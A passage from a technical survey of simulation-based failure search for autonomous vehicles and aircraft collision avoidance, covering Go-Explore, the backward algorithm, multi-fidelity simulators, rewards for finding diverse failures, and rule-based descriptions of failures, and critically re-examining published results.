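Much more realistic pedestrian models now exist. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated pedestrian to cross busy roads. It sees at most the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, slightly misjudges their distance, and decides every 0.3 seconds whether to stop, walk, run or step back. Each change takes effect after about a third of a second. The pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the other side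 and loses 120 for a collision, with smaller penalties for near misses, delay and effort. Across 6,000 simulated crossings, it hesitated more in denser traffic, as people do, and sometimes started to cross and then retreated. In separate tests, it accepted shorter gaps after a long wait.

Such a model could replace the zero-mean normal distribution, because its policy gives a probability for each of the four movements at each decision. A pedestrian would be very unlikely to turn into a moving car, so the search would have to find crashes that an attentive person could get into. The likelihood term would serve part of the purpose of the blame rules that Corso and colleagues used.

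However, Wang and colleagues trained their pedestrian model to avoid collisions and checked it mainly against trends, such as more hesitation in heavy traffic. That training doesn't show how often a real person steps out while looking at a phone. A model that makes careless pedestrians almost impossible would hide crashes that a car should be ready for, whereas the simpler model exaggerated them.

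## Finding a crash when nothing guides the search

Both crosswalk solvers used a miss distance, so they could learn from runs that came close to a crash. A tester may have no such measure, or only a misleading one. Without a miss distance, every run without a crash ends with the same fixed penalty, so the solver must find a crash by chance before it can learn anything about crashes.

### A reward that favours ordinary behaviour

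Until the solver finds a failure, the likelihood reward steers it away from failures. Suppose a neural-network solver tests the hovering drone, which fails in one random run out of 740, without being given the miss distance. A batch of 100 runs has an 87% chance of containing no failure. In such a batch, a run whose pushes add up to 8.9 gets the same penalty as one whose pushes add up to −5. Only the likelihood reward differs between runs, and it is highest when the wind is calm, so the solver learns to keep the pushes small. If it narrows the standard deviation of its pushes from 1 to 0.8, the drone fails in only one run out of about 11,000, and the next batch is even less likely to contain a failure.

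Reinforcement learning researchers call this a hard-exploration problem. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) defines it as a complex task with very infrequent or deceptive feedback. Without a miss distance, a search for failures gets feedback that is both infrequent and deceptive. The paper's examples are two Atari games. Before Go-Explore, the best algorithm had finished the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* in one of ten tries, and no algorithm had scored above zero in *Pitfall*.

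### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, the algorithm that set new records on both games, remembers the situations it has reached and goes back to them before trying anything new. It sorts situations into groups called cells and stores a path to each cell. In 2020 Koren and Kochenderfer adapted it to adaptive stress testing. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver selects a cell from its pool.
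2. It returns to that cell by restarting the simulator and replaying the stored disturbances.
3. From there it explores with random disturbances.
4. It adds any new cells it reaches to the pool. If it reaches a known cell by a better path, it keeps the better path.

For Atari games, the cells came from shrunken images of the screen. A black-box simulator may provide nothing similar, so Koren and Kochenderfer defined a cell by the time step and the latest disturbance, rounded to a coarse grid. The solver has both without access to the simulator's internal state.

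The solver chooses a cell based on the cell's estimated value and on how often it has chosen the cell and passed through it. Each count n adds w/√(n + 0.001) to the cell's score, where the weight w is 0.1 for times chosen and 0.3 for times passed through. A cell that the solver has passed through once and never chosen scores about 3.5 on these counts, which drops to about 0.4 after the solver chooses it once. The search therefore strongly favours new cells, even those late in the run. The tree search used on ACAS X, by contrast, rarely controlled more than the first few steps.

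These cells describe a situation crudely because they leave out everything before the latest disturbance. A pedestrian who has hurried for two seconds and one who has strolled fall into the same cell if the solver disturbs them in the same way at step 20. The pool keeps only one of the two paths, so keeping the more likely one can mean discarding the path of the hurrying pedestrian, who was closer to being hit.

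### Three versions of the crosswalk

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with tree search and deep reinforcement learning on three versions of the crosswalk scene.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's starting distance | 4 metres | 6 metres | 6 metres |
| Length of a run | 50 steps of 0.1 seconds | 50 steps of 0.1 seconds | 100 steps of 0.05 seconds |
| Miss distance in the reward | Yes | No | No |
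| Deep reinforcement learning | Likeliest failure | No failure | No failure |
| Tree search | Failure | Likeliest failure | No failure |
| Go-Explore | Least likely failure | Failure | Only solver to find one |

Of the three versions, only the easy one ends in a collision without disturbances. If the car starts 35 metres away, as in 2018, an undisturbed pedestrian is 1.6 to 2.9 metres short of the middle of the lane when the car arrives, depending on which published walking speed is right. The solver has to make the pedestrian walk faster, but the reward does not guide it towards doing so.

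The hard version covers the same five seconds as the medium one in twice as many steps. This makes random exploration weaker, because independent accelerations cancel out more when the solver redraws them twice as often. The spread of the pedestrian's final position shrinks by a factor of √2, so a displacement of three standard deviations in the medium version is one of 4.2 in the hard version, and its probability falls from about one in 740 to one in 90,000. The same number of simulation steps also allows only half as many runs.

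Each solver ran for 100 rounds with a batch size of 500. If that means 500 time steps, as it did in the 2018 experiments, each solver had 50,000 steps in total, or 1,000 runs of the medium version. In 2018, the deep learning solver needed about 800,000 steps even with a miss distance to guide it. The deep learning solver's failure to find a crash here shows that it is slow without guidance, but a longer search might have succeeded.

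Go-Explore's failures had poor likelihood scores in the hard version. The score is the sum of the Mahalanobis score, −M, over the run, so a run without disturbances scores 0. Go-Explore's failures scored roughly between −1,500 and −500, while a 100-step run with six disturbances per step, drawn at random from the disturbance model, would score about −235. The crashes were far less likely than ordinary noise, partly because Go-Explore drew disturbances uniformly from the allowed range and so picked extreme ones too often. These failures show that a crash is possible but are unlikely to resemble the most likely crash.

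### Working backwards from a known crash

Once a solver has found any crash, however improbable, the backward algorithm can use it to train a neural network. Salimans and Chen introduced the algorithm in 2018 to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from a single demonstration. Training begins a few steps before the end of the path to that crash, where a crash is easy to cause. Once the network reliably does well from there, the starting point moves a little earlier, and this continues until the network controls the whole run.

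The drone makes the gain easy to calculate. Suppose a search has found a clumsy failure with three pushes of 3 followed by six calm steps. The squared pushes add up to 27, against 9 for the most likely failure. These are the best paths from each starting point:

| Training starts after | Best remaining pushes | Sum of squares for the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 0 at each of six steps | 27 |
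| Step 2 | 0.43 at each of seven steps | 19.3 |
| Step 1 | 0.75 at each of eight steps | 13.5 |
| The beginning | 1 at each of nine steps | 9 |

At every stage the network is already close to a failure, so it reaches failures often, and the likelihood reward can guide it to more likely ones without pulling the search away from failures. A solver that started from scratch would have to find a failure and make it likely at the same time.

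The result still depends on the original path. If the drone can also fail in the other direction, the algorithm will keep refining the failure it was given, even if the other one is more likely.

In the crosswalk experiments, Koren and Kochenderfer ran the backward algorithm on every failure the three solvers had found, and each became more likely. In the easy version, the refined paths from tree search and deep learning scored close to 0, the best possible score. Go-Explore's refined path improved greatly but remained worse than deep learning's unrefined one. In the medium version, tree search's refined path scored better than Go-Explore's. In the hard version, Go-Explore's failure was the only one to refine, and it still scored far below an ordinary random run.

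The refinement ran for the same 100 rounds as the original searches but with batches ten times as large, and Koren and Kochenderfer did not give the original solvers a matching simulation budget. Deep learning was still improving when its search stopped, so more training alone might have produced some of its gain. The benefit of refinement is more convincing for tree search and Go-Explore, which had barely improved after their first failure.

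In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, Koren (2021) concluded that the backward algorithm can often improve failures found by any reinforcement learning method, with or without a miss distance. This suggests using any solver to find a crash, then using the backward algorithm to turn it into a more likely one.

### Exploring without hand-made cells

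Newer methods avoid cells by measuring how unfamiliar a situation is. One method uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on every situation the search visits. The second network's error is small on situations like those it has seen and large on new ones, so it can serve as a reward for novelty.

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) applies this to failure search with a tool called CureFuzz. The novelty signal helped it find a more varied set of crashes. The signal also takes less computation than the one in MDPFuzz, an earlier tool that estimates how densely the search has covered the region around a state.

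*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) argues that training a network to seek novelty wastes effort, because the reward changes every time the network learns something. Its method, Go-With-Uncertainty, runs a group of simulations in parallel (32 in some experiments), each taking random actions for 3 to 20 steps at a time. When a simulation reaches a dead end, the algorithm replaces it with a copy of the one with the highest reward so far, using novelty to break ties. If every simulation reaches a dead end, they all go back to an earlier state.

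On hard Atari games, Mhammedi and Cohan's method took about a tenth as many simulation steps as methods that train on novelty. They then used the backward algorithm to turn the best paths into trained policies, following the same two-stage plan as Koren and Kochenderfer. Their method doesn't need deterministic simulations or a hand-made grid.

Mhammedi and Cohan tested their method on games and simulated robots, and a tester would have to change it to search for failures. The winner rule compares reward first, so with a likelihood reward at every step, two runs would almost never tie and the algorithm would keep copying the most ordinary run. The tester could leave likelihood out while exploring and bring it back for the backward algorithm. A dead end would then be any run in which a crash is no longer possible, for example because the car has already passed the pedestrian. The simulator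 would also have to expose enough of its state for the networks to detect what is new.

### Carrying a crash from a cheap simulator to a detailed one

The known crash can also come from another simulator. In 2021 Koren and colleagues searched for failures in a fast simulator and used the backward algorithm to adapt them to a slower, more detailed one. Detailed simulators compute realistic physics or sensor data, so searching one from scratch can take a great deal of computing time.

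A failure found in the simpler simulator doesn't have to reproduce exactly in the detailed one. Replaying its disturbances leads to slightly different positions and speeds, and the car may stop in time. But the last few steps of the replay still bring the car and pedestrian close together, so the network has only a small error to correct before the starting point moves to an earlier step. The likelihood scores of the two simulators may not be comparable. If the simpler simulator takes steps of half a second and the detailed one takes steps of a tenth of a second, a disturbance held for half a second counts once in the first and five times in the second.

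Koren and colleagues tried this in five case studies, each with a different mismatch between the simulators, such as in the length of the time step. The last used NVIDIA's DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator. The backward algorithm needed considerably fewer steps in the detailed simulator than a search run entirely there.

Some failures found in the faster simulator do not occur in the detailed one, so Koren and colleagues included a rule for rejecting a failure that the algorithm cannot reproduce. They also tried starting with the network trained in the faster simulator. This did not always help, and in some runs the network found no failure. Training had probably narrowed the disturbances it tried to those close to what worked in the faster simulator, so it explored too little to adapt to the detailed one.

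The savings count only steps in the detailed simulator, with steps in the faster simulator listed separately. That is reasonable if the faster steps take almost no computing time. Suppose, for illustration, that a direct search needs 100,000 detailed steps, while the two-stage search needs 100,000 fast steps and 40,000 detailed ones. If the fast simulator is 100 times faster, the two-stage search takes as long as 41,000 detailed steps. If it is only 1.8 times faster, the search takes as long as about 95,600, and almost all of the saving disappears. The savings also depend on the detailed simulator being able to save its state, because a run that begins training at step 45 would otherwise have to repeat the first 44 steps.

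The speed ratio of 1.8 comes from a real pair of simulators. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, found that their simpler simulators were between 1.8 and 4 times as fast as the detailed ones. They ran 592 driving scenarios in both kinds to see how often the results matched. The simpler simulators gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles and modeled the car's motion in less detail.

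The simulators agreed on whether the car failed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Almost all of this agreement was on harmless runs, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. When they disagreed, the simpler one had usually missed a failure that occurred in the detailed one. This is a serious problem for any method that takes its starting points from a simpler simulator. The backward algorithm can reject a false failure, but it can't start from one that the simpler simulator missed. In a scenario where a slower car cuts in front of Autoware Mini, six searches in the simpler simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failure that also occurred in the detailed simulator.

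Sorokin and colleagues therefore choose a simulator for each scenario. A classifier predicts whether the simpler and more detailed simulators will agree, and the scenario runs in the simpler one only if the classifier is confident that they will. With the same time budget, this found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as testing in the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The classifier found only 17% more failures than choosing the simulator at random for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. The published counts imply that random choice found about 1.8 and 2.2 times as many failures, respectively, as testing only in the detailed simulator. Most of the gains seem to come from mixing the simulators, though Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier. The classifier also let real failures through. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in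 the simpler simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for an emergency-braking scenario with a pedestrian, and 16% failed for FrenetiX.

Another approach corrects the low-fidelity simulator's results instead of choosing when to trust them. Parashar and colleagues predict the risk of a scenario in the target system, then adjust the prediction using the low-fidelity system's results on similar scenarios. The size of the adjustment depends on how strongly the two systems' results are correlated on those scenarios. In a motion-planning task, the correlation around failures was only about 0.15, so the adjustment was close to zero and helped little. In a task that compared real driving images with synthetic copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and the share of failures that the predictor recognised rose from 18% to 49%.

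*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) extends the idea to a series of increasingly accurate simulators. The method fits a statistical model to the gap in robustness between each simulator and the next, then uses it to choose which input to try and in which simulator. A tester could use any of these methods to choose which failures found with little computation are worth the additional computation of the backward algorithm.

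### Asking people what looks dangerous

People can also supply the missing guidance by pointing out dangerous situations. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023), first presented at a robotics conference in 2021, takes this approach. Every search still starts from ordinary traffic, but the reward uses the human judgement to give the solver a signal at every step.

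The system under test was a neural network that drove a car on a simulated three-lane highway with 40 other vehicles. It could change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. The solver, a tree search, chose among the same five actions for each of the eight nearest vehicles, which gives 390,625 combinations per step. Du and Driggs-Campbell had no probabilities for these choices. They left likelihood out of the reward because lane changes have no natural average from which to measure a Mahalanobis distance, and because drivers react to one another.

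People labelled recorded states as dangerous or safe, and a second neural network, the classifier, learned to predict the labels. It ran several times on each state, with different weights on each run, giving an average danger score μ and a variance σ². The reward at each step was (1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h, where β is a constant and h is the distance to the vehicle ahead. The reward therefore relies more on distance when the classifier is unsure. But a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the factor 1 − σ² never falls below 0.75, even when the classifier is close to guessing. As printed, the formula also rewards a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, which is presumably a sign error.

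Du and Driggs-Campbell compared this with a reward based on distance alone, and measured the share of each failing run in which the car broke the safe-distance rules of responsibility-sensitive safety. The median share rose for both starting arrangements of the traffic, in one case from 21% to 32%. Part of the increase follows from the reward, since a solver that collects points for every dangerous step scores higher by prolonging the danger before the crash.

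They also tried using the value that the driving network assigns to each action. A state counted as critical if the best action's value was much higher than the average. This barely improved on the distance reward. A car safely following another with vehicles on both sides has one good action and several terrible ones, so the state counts as critical although nothing is wrong. Just before an unavoidable crash, all the actions are equally bad, so the state doesn't count as critical.

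A language model might replace the human labellers at lower cost. But *SPHINX* (2026), a paper on stress-testing learned driving policies, warns that such a model may describe plausible traffic well without identifying where a particular policy is weak. Human labellers have the same limitation, because they mark what looks dangerous to an onlooker. A classifier trained on their labels will give little help in finding a crash that begins with a situation that looked safe to them.

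## Finding different failures and describing them by rules

A solver can work well and still give an engineer very little to fix, because it may keep finding similar failures. The reward in adaptive stress testing is highest for one path and does not fall when a failure resembles the previous one. Once tree search has found a crash, the early disturbances that led to it have the best average return, so the solver keeps reusing them and varies only what follows. A neural-network solver narrows its disturbances around those that caused failures. For example, all 25 failures that Corso and colleagues found with the standard reward showed a pedestrian walking up to a stopped car.

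Warner and colleagues saw the same collapse on their truck, where the sensor errors in the solver's crashes all followed a similar pattern. Their second method, a diffusion-based failure sampler, crashed the truck in only about 3% of its runs and used roughly 52 cents of computing per collision, compared with 2 cents for the solver. But its collisions were more varied and much more likely, with an average log-likelihood of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for the solver's. The solver is meant to search for likely failures, and the fixed penalty for harmless runs is probably part of the reason it found less likely ones. In short trials, lowering the penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 raised the average log-likelihood from −5,360 to −2,124 and cut the failure rate from 96% to 72%. The main runs used 5,000.

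### Where one kind of failure ends

A failure mode is a region of similar failures. The border between two modes is sometimes obvious. If the hovering drone can fail to the left or to the right, any gradual change from one failure to the other passes through harmless runs. But there is no such gap between a steady push of 1 and a single gust of 9. The wind can shift gradually from one pattern to the other with the total fixed at 9, and every pattern in between brings the drone down. These failures form one region but may need different fixes, so the engineer has to decide whether to count them as one mode or two.

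A program that counts failures has to make the same decision. *Dynasto* (2026), a tool for testing self-driving software, compares crashes by the relative positions and speeds of the tested car and the other vehicle over the last eight steps before impact, and discards near-duplicates. Two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets can still count as distinct by this measure, so the tool also detects events such as cut-ins and braking. Eight steps would be a poor choice for ACAS X, where the decisive crossing can come 15 or 20 seconds before the near collision.

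### Rewarding the solver for something new

Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a failure scores more if it differs from the failures already found. They compare the routes that road users take, not the disturbances. To compare two routes, the program cuts each into the same number of segments, n, and finds the average position within each segment. The dissimilarity D is the average distance between matching segments:

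D = (1/n) × (|c₁ − c₁′| + … + |cₙ − cₙ′|)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the average positions on one route and c₁′ to cₙ′ those on the other. Because n is fixed, the routes can have different numbers of steps. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in a straight line and is at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres at successive steps. With three segments, the average positions are 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 metres. A pedestrian who takes the same line at half the speed, in twelve steps, has averages of 0.75, 2.75 and 4.75 metres, so D is 0.25 metres. If the second pedestrian instead crosses at the same speed as the first but 2 metres further along the road, D is 2 metres. The measure therefore barely changes with walking speed, which can determine whether the car has time to stop.

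In the standard reward, a failure ends the run with a score of zero. In the new reward, the final score is γ times the average dissimilarity between this failure and those on a list of the best so far. The tester chooses γ and the length of the list. If γ is 10 and a new failure is 3 metres from the others on average, the bonus is 30 points. This offsets 30 extra points of Mahalanobis penalty, so the solver will accept a much less likely path to reach a different failure. Corso and colleagues report neither their value of γ nor the likelihood of the failures.

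Averaging the dissimilarity over all known failures is a questionable choice. Suppose 24 of the 25 known failures are copies of one crash and the last is a crash 10 metres away. Another copy of the last crash has an average dissimilarity of 9.6, while a new kind of crash 10 metres from both has 10, so the solver gains almost nothing by finding the new kind. The distance to the nearest known failure would be 0 for the copy and 10 for the new kind.

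In the experiment, two cars approached a crosswalk on a single-lane road, with a pedestrian stepping out from each side. Tree search ran for the same number of iterations under both rewards and returned 25 failures each time.

| Type of failure | Standard reward | With dissimilarity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to the stopped first car | 25 | 15 |
| First car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
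| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

An engineer could act on the ten new failures, since each involves a car that drove badly. The other 15, 60% of the list, are still of the original kind. Corso and colleagues tested the bonus separately from the blame rules that count only crashes with improper driving, and left combining the two to future work. Using both might have replaced those 15 as well.

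Du and Driggs-Campbell, who worked on that study, again added knowledge about driving to the reward in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), and tree search found more varied failures at a crosswalk. Their later reward is based on human judgements of danger instead of likelihood. They describe the failures it produced as more diverse because the share of dangerous states varied more from run to run. But that share doesn't measure how the failures differ, since two runs can both be dangerous a third of the time for unrelated reasons.

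### Learning several modes at once

A model that learns the whole distribution of failures doesn't need a bonus for novelty. Wang and colleagues scored the failures generated in their intersection experiments by density, which is high when the generated failures fall where true failures are common. Their diffusion model scored 0.89 and the cross-entropy method scored 0.64.

These models can also miss a kind of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes training one model on cars arriving from several roads. Crashes with cars from one road were far more frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model overlooked the others. Given the 500-fold gap between the most and least dangerous roads in Wang and colleagues' random runs, a representative sample of 1,000 failures from those two roads would contain about two of the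 rare kind. A tester who wants to see every kind has to sample each road separately and record how common each kind of failure is.

Parashar and colleagues choose each new test by a rule that favours scenarios resembling realistic ones and also spreads the tests over different kinds of failure.

### Sorting near collisions with a tree of rules

When a search finds many different failures, an engineer has to sort them. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, automated the sorting for ACAS X with a grammar-based decision tree. An ordinary decision tree sorts records by yes-or-no tests on single measurements, such as whether an aircraft was below 3,000 feet at second 12. That works badly on encounters, because the same event can happen at second 12 in one and second 20 in another.

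The new tree can use any question that a grammar can generate. A grammar is a set of instructions for building expressions out of parts. The parts here are "at some point", "at all times", "and", "not" and comparisons between numbers. Lee and colleagues give this rule as an example: "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". They first tried the method on recordings of eight words in Australian sign language. One rule it learned separates "different" from "same" by whether the right palm ever faces upwards. The trees identified 98.7% of the signs correctly, compared with 75.9% for ordinary decision trees.

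The program builds the tree from the top:

1. It starts with all the records together.
2. It searches the grammar for the question that best separates the labelled classes, here near collisions and harmless encounters. Genetic programming, which recombines and mutates the best expressions, worked slightly better than the other search methods.
3. It splits the records by their answers and repeats the search on each part, down to a set depth.

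Each group at the bottom has a description made of all the answers that lead to it.

The ACAS X data came from stress-testing a prototype and covered 10,000 encounters, 863 of them near collisions, with 77 quantities recorded every second. One of the trees produced 16 groups, six of which contained the near collisions. Two of the six, sudden vertical accelerations and crossings during a pilot's reaction time, match groups that Lee and colleagues had made by hand.

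A third group has no obvious counterpart among those made by hand. The aircraft cross in altitude early on, while no advisory is active. ACAS X predicts that they will keep separating and does not issue an alert, to avoid a needless one, but they turn back towards each other. In the published example, they cross at 19 seconds and nearly collide at 38 seconds.

The tree is built to separate near collisions from harmless encounters, and it groups failures only as a by-product. If one question distinguishes two different faults from harmless encounters, the tree can leave both faults in one group. It can also split off very small groups, such as the one with the sudden acceleration, which contained only two encounters. The tree does not use path likelihood, so a group's size shows how often the search produced such cases, not how often pilots would meet them.

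Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data*, had already used temporal logic to group recordings without labels. The engineer supplies a formula with adjustable numbers, and the program groups the recordings by the values that fit each one. NASA now distributes grammar-based decision trees with adaptive stress testing in the AdaStress package.

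### Searching for the rule itself

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search directly for an expression in signal temporal logic such that the system fails whenever the disturbances satisfy it, instead of collecting failures and then explaining them. The search starts with 1,000 random expressions. For each one, the program samples disturbance paths that satisfy it from the disturbance model and simulates them. The expression's score is the average likelihood of these paths, with runs without a failure counted as zero. Genetic programming then improves the expressions over 30 generations.

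In one scene, the tested car is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The tested car is 15 metres from the centre of the intersection, and the oncoming car is 29 metres away, moving at 10 metres per second. Normally the tested car turns first and gets clear. In each 0.18-second step, the oncoming driver usually behaves normally, but may change speed a little (probability 0.01 in each direction) or a lot (0.001), switch the turn signal, or change the intended direction (0.001 each).

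In the rule the search returned, the oncoming car accelerates hard in each of the first two steps. The tested car has judged the gap from the oncoming car's earlier speed, and the oncoming car just reaches it as the tested car finishes turning. Of the runs that followed the rule, 96.8% ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% when Corso and Kochenderfer chose among all seven options with equal probability.

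They repeated the search from two other starting positions, in which the tested car should wait for the oncoming car to pass. The last column below follows from the probabilities in the disturbance model.

| Rule for the oncoming car | Runs that fail under the rule | Chance that the rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates hard in each of the first two steps | 96.8% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Signals a turn at the first step but drives straight on | 99.4% | 1 in 1,000 |
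| Signals or brakes hard in each of the first two steps | 16.4% | 1 in 250,000 |

The second rule is the most useful because it shows that the car trusts turn signals, and a driver could plausibly signal by mistake. Because a rule covers many paths, multiplying the last two columns gives a lower bound on the failure probability from that starting position. For this rule, the bound is about one in 1,000.

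The third rule does not meet Corso and Kochenderfer's goal, because five in six of the runs that satisfy it are harmless. The score averages over runs and does not require every run to fail, so a rule can get the best score from a few likely failures.

The published comparison overstates the method's advantage in two ways. Its "likelihood" of 0.78 for the first rule is the average probability of the disturbance at each step, not the likelihood of the path, which is below one in a million. It also omits the simulation runs needed for the search. Thirty generations of 1,000 expressions need about 30,000 runs even at one run each, and at a failure rate of 0.8% the same number of baseline runs would have produced about 240 collisions. The method does produce a rule that an engineer can read, and it finds more likely failures because it leaves every disturbance that the rule doesn't mention to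 the disturbance model.

With continuous disturbances, each rule describes little more than a single path. In a crosswalk simulation, the best rule was that the pedestrian's acceleration is always exactly 0.019 metres per second squared in one direction and −0.026 in the other. Every run that followed this rule failed. Those accelerations shift a pedestrian by only about 15 centimetres in three seconds, so the pedestrian walks almost as usual. The cause must lie in the starting positions and in how the car reacts, which the rule doesn't mention.

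### Rules about the system and rules about the sample

Corso and Kochenderfer test each rule with new simulations, so the 96.8% describes the simulated car's behavior from one starting position. A decision tree learns its rules from existing runs, so what the rules mean depends on how testers collected those runs.

The published scores for the ACAS X trees are averages over the two classes. Working backwards from these averages shows that the trees recognised about 84% of the near collisions and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless encounters. Near collisions made up 8.6% of this dataset, so about 72% of the flagged encounters were near collisions. In ordinary simulated traffic, about one encounter in 5,700 is a near collision, so with the same error rates only about one flagged encounter in 200 would be one. The rules help to explain failures that have already happened, but they would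 give too many false alarms to be a good warning system.

Crash reports from real roads have a similar problem. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) divides 2,380 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles into four groups, then looks for rules in each group. A rule is a combination of features that occur together unusually often, limited to three features to avoid overfitting. In the group of fully automated cars, some of the rules pick out Toyota vehicles reported by the company Zoox. These rules reflect the company's test fleet and how it reports crashes, and don't explain why the crashes happened.

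A tester with a simulator can check a rule in two ways. The first is to generate new runs that satisfy the rule and see whether most of them fail. The second is to take a known failure, change only the part that the rule mentions, and see whether the failure disappears. Corso and Kochenderfer made only the first check. The second would show whether the rule contains anything unnecessary.

### Typical failures and named groups

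Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, rather than logical rules, to summarise 300 of the truck collisions their solver found. This method finds the few patterns of noise that account for most of the differences between the runs. They sorted the runs into three groups by these patterns and worked out a typical sequence of sensor errors for each, an "eigenfailure". Replaying the three sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The analysis also showed which moments mattered most, usually those just before impact.

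For errors along the road, the first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation. Much of the rest may be ordinary noise that plays no part in the crash, as in most of the drone's failures, and the successful replays support this. Sorting the failures before averaging them is essential, because the drone's left and right failures average to calm air. Warner and colleagues also describe the failures from the solver that produced the three groups as following a single pattern, so whether the truck has one failure mode here or three depends on how finely the failures are grouped.

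In the typical sequences, the errors lean to the right before a leftward error causes the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute this lean to the solver's attempt to maximise its reward. But the disturbance model is centred on zero, so a needless error in either direction makes the path less likely. The lean therefore reflects the solver rather than the truck, and a better-trained solver should have removed it.

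Language models can now describe such groups in words. *CorrectAD* (2025) starts from experts' written explanations of driving failures. A language model extracts keywords from them, and a clustering algorithm sorts the keywords into classes. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses no expert explanations. Instead, a model that reads images proposes a cause for each failure from the frames around it. A second model groups these explanations several times using differently worded instructions, merges the results into one list of named failure modes, and assigns each failure to the modes that fit.

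On 100 simulated kitchen-robot failures that experts had already sorted into eight modes, the merged list covered all eight. The explanations of individual failures were less reliable. Another language model judged that 76% of them agreed with the experts' explanations, but only 57% did for real robots. Gupta and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can be wrong and that there is no single correct list of modes. They suggest checking the causes in simulation.

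They also ran a practical test on an indoor robot that steers by camera. Its failure modes included featureless walls and thin protruding objects. Collecting extra training data in places with those features reduced the robot's failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same amount of data from evenly spread locations reduced it only to 34%. The names of the failure modes may not be exactly right, but they helped locate places where the robot was weak.

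## Cars in traffic with several other vehicles

The crosswalk searches controlled one or two pedestrians. On a busy road, every nearby driver can brake, accelerate or change lanes at each step, so the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Six neighbours with five manoeuvres each have 15,625 combinations per step, and eight neighbours with 33 manoeuvres each have 1.4 trillion. The number of starting conditions grows in the same way. Five cars, each with a starting position and speed, have ten starting values, and trying just three settings of each would take 59,049 searches.

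The other drivers also have to behave believably. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles closest to a simulated car so that the car would crash. In one crash, a vehicle cut in from the right, another moved over from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, leaving the car no way out. Each manoeuvre is plausible on its own, but three drivers acting independently would rarely make them together.

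### One search for many starting positions

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a single neural network to find failures from a range of starting conditions. They tested it on the crosswalk with one pedestrian. That scene is much simpler than traffic, but its starting conditions still take five numbers to describe: two for the pedestrian's position and one each for the walking speed, the car's position and the car's speed.

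The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it receives the starting numbers and its own previous disturbance, but not the simulator's state. The starting numbers and the disturbances so far identify the situation, as the lists of seeds did in the ACAS X searches.

For comparison, Koren and Kochenderfer split each of the five ranges in half, which gives 32 regions, and ran a separate search from the middle of each region. Each score below is the sum of the Mahalanobis penalties over a run, so a collision without any disturbance would score 0.

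| Solver | Starts with a collision, out of 32 | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, one per start | 21 | −146 | −193 |
| Ordinary network, one per start | 29 | −139 | −230 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 | −126 | −236 |
| Single recurrent network, same starts | 25 | −99 | −148 |
| Single recurrent network, best start in each region | 32 | −92 | −134 |

The single network found more likely collisions, on average, than any of the separate searches. It settled on a solution after about 100 rounds of training, while the separate recurrent networks together were still improving after 500. But it found five fewer collisions than those networks from the same 32 starts. This partly explains its better average, because the averages include only collisions, so failing on the hardest starts removes low scores from a solver's average. The last row is not comparable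 with the others, since that solver could try several starts in each region and keep the best.

All of these scores are poor. The middle of the starting range nearly matches the easy crosswalk scene from the 2020 Go-Explore experiments, in which the pedestrian gets hit without any disturbance and refined paths scored close to 0. Each step of random noise lowers the score by about 2.35 points, so the best score of −92 equals about 39 such steps. The network probably learned which starts lead to a collision without learning to remove the unnecessary disturbances.

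As in the ACAS X searches, the score does not include the likelihood of the starting conditions. Koren and Kochenderfer sampled these conditions uniformly, but a tester with traffic data could add their log-likelihood to the reward.

*Dynasto* handles starting positions in a separate stage. It first trains another vehicle to cause crashes on a two-lane road from a narrow range of starts. A genetic algorithm then varies both vehicles' positions, lanes, headings and speeds while replaying the manoeuvres that caused the earlier crashes. The tested car reacts live, but the other vehicle only follows its recording. With the same total of 4,000 runs, the two stages together found 60% to 70% more crashes that met the tool's validity rules than training alone.

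### Splitting a scene into pairs

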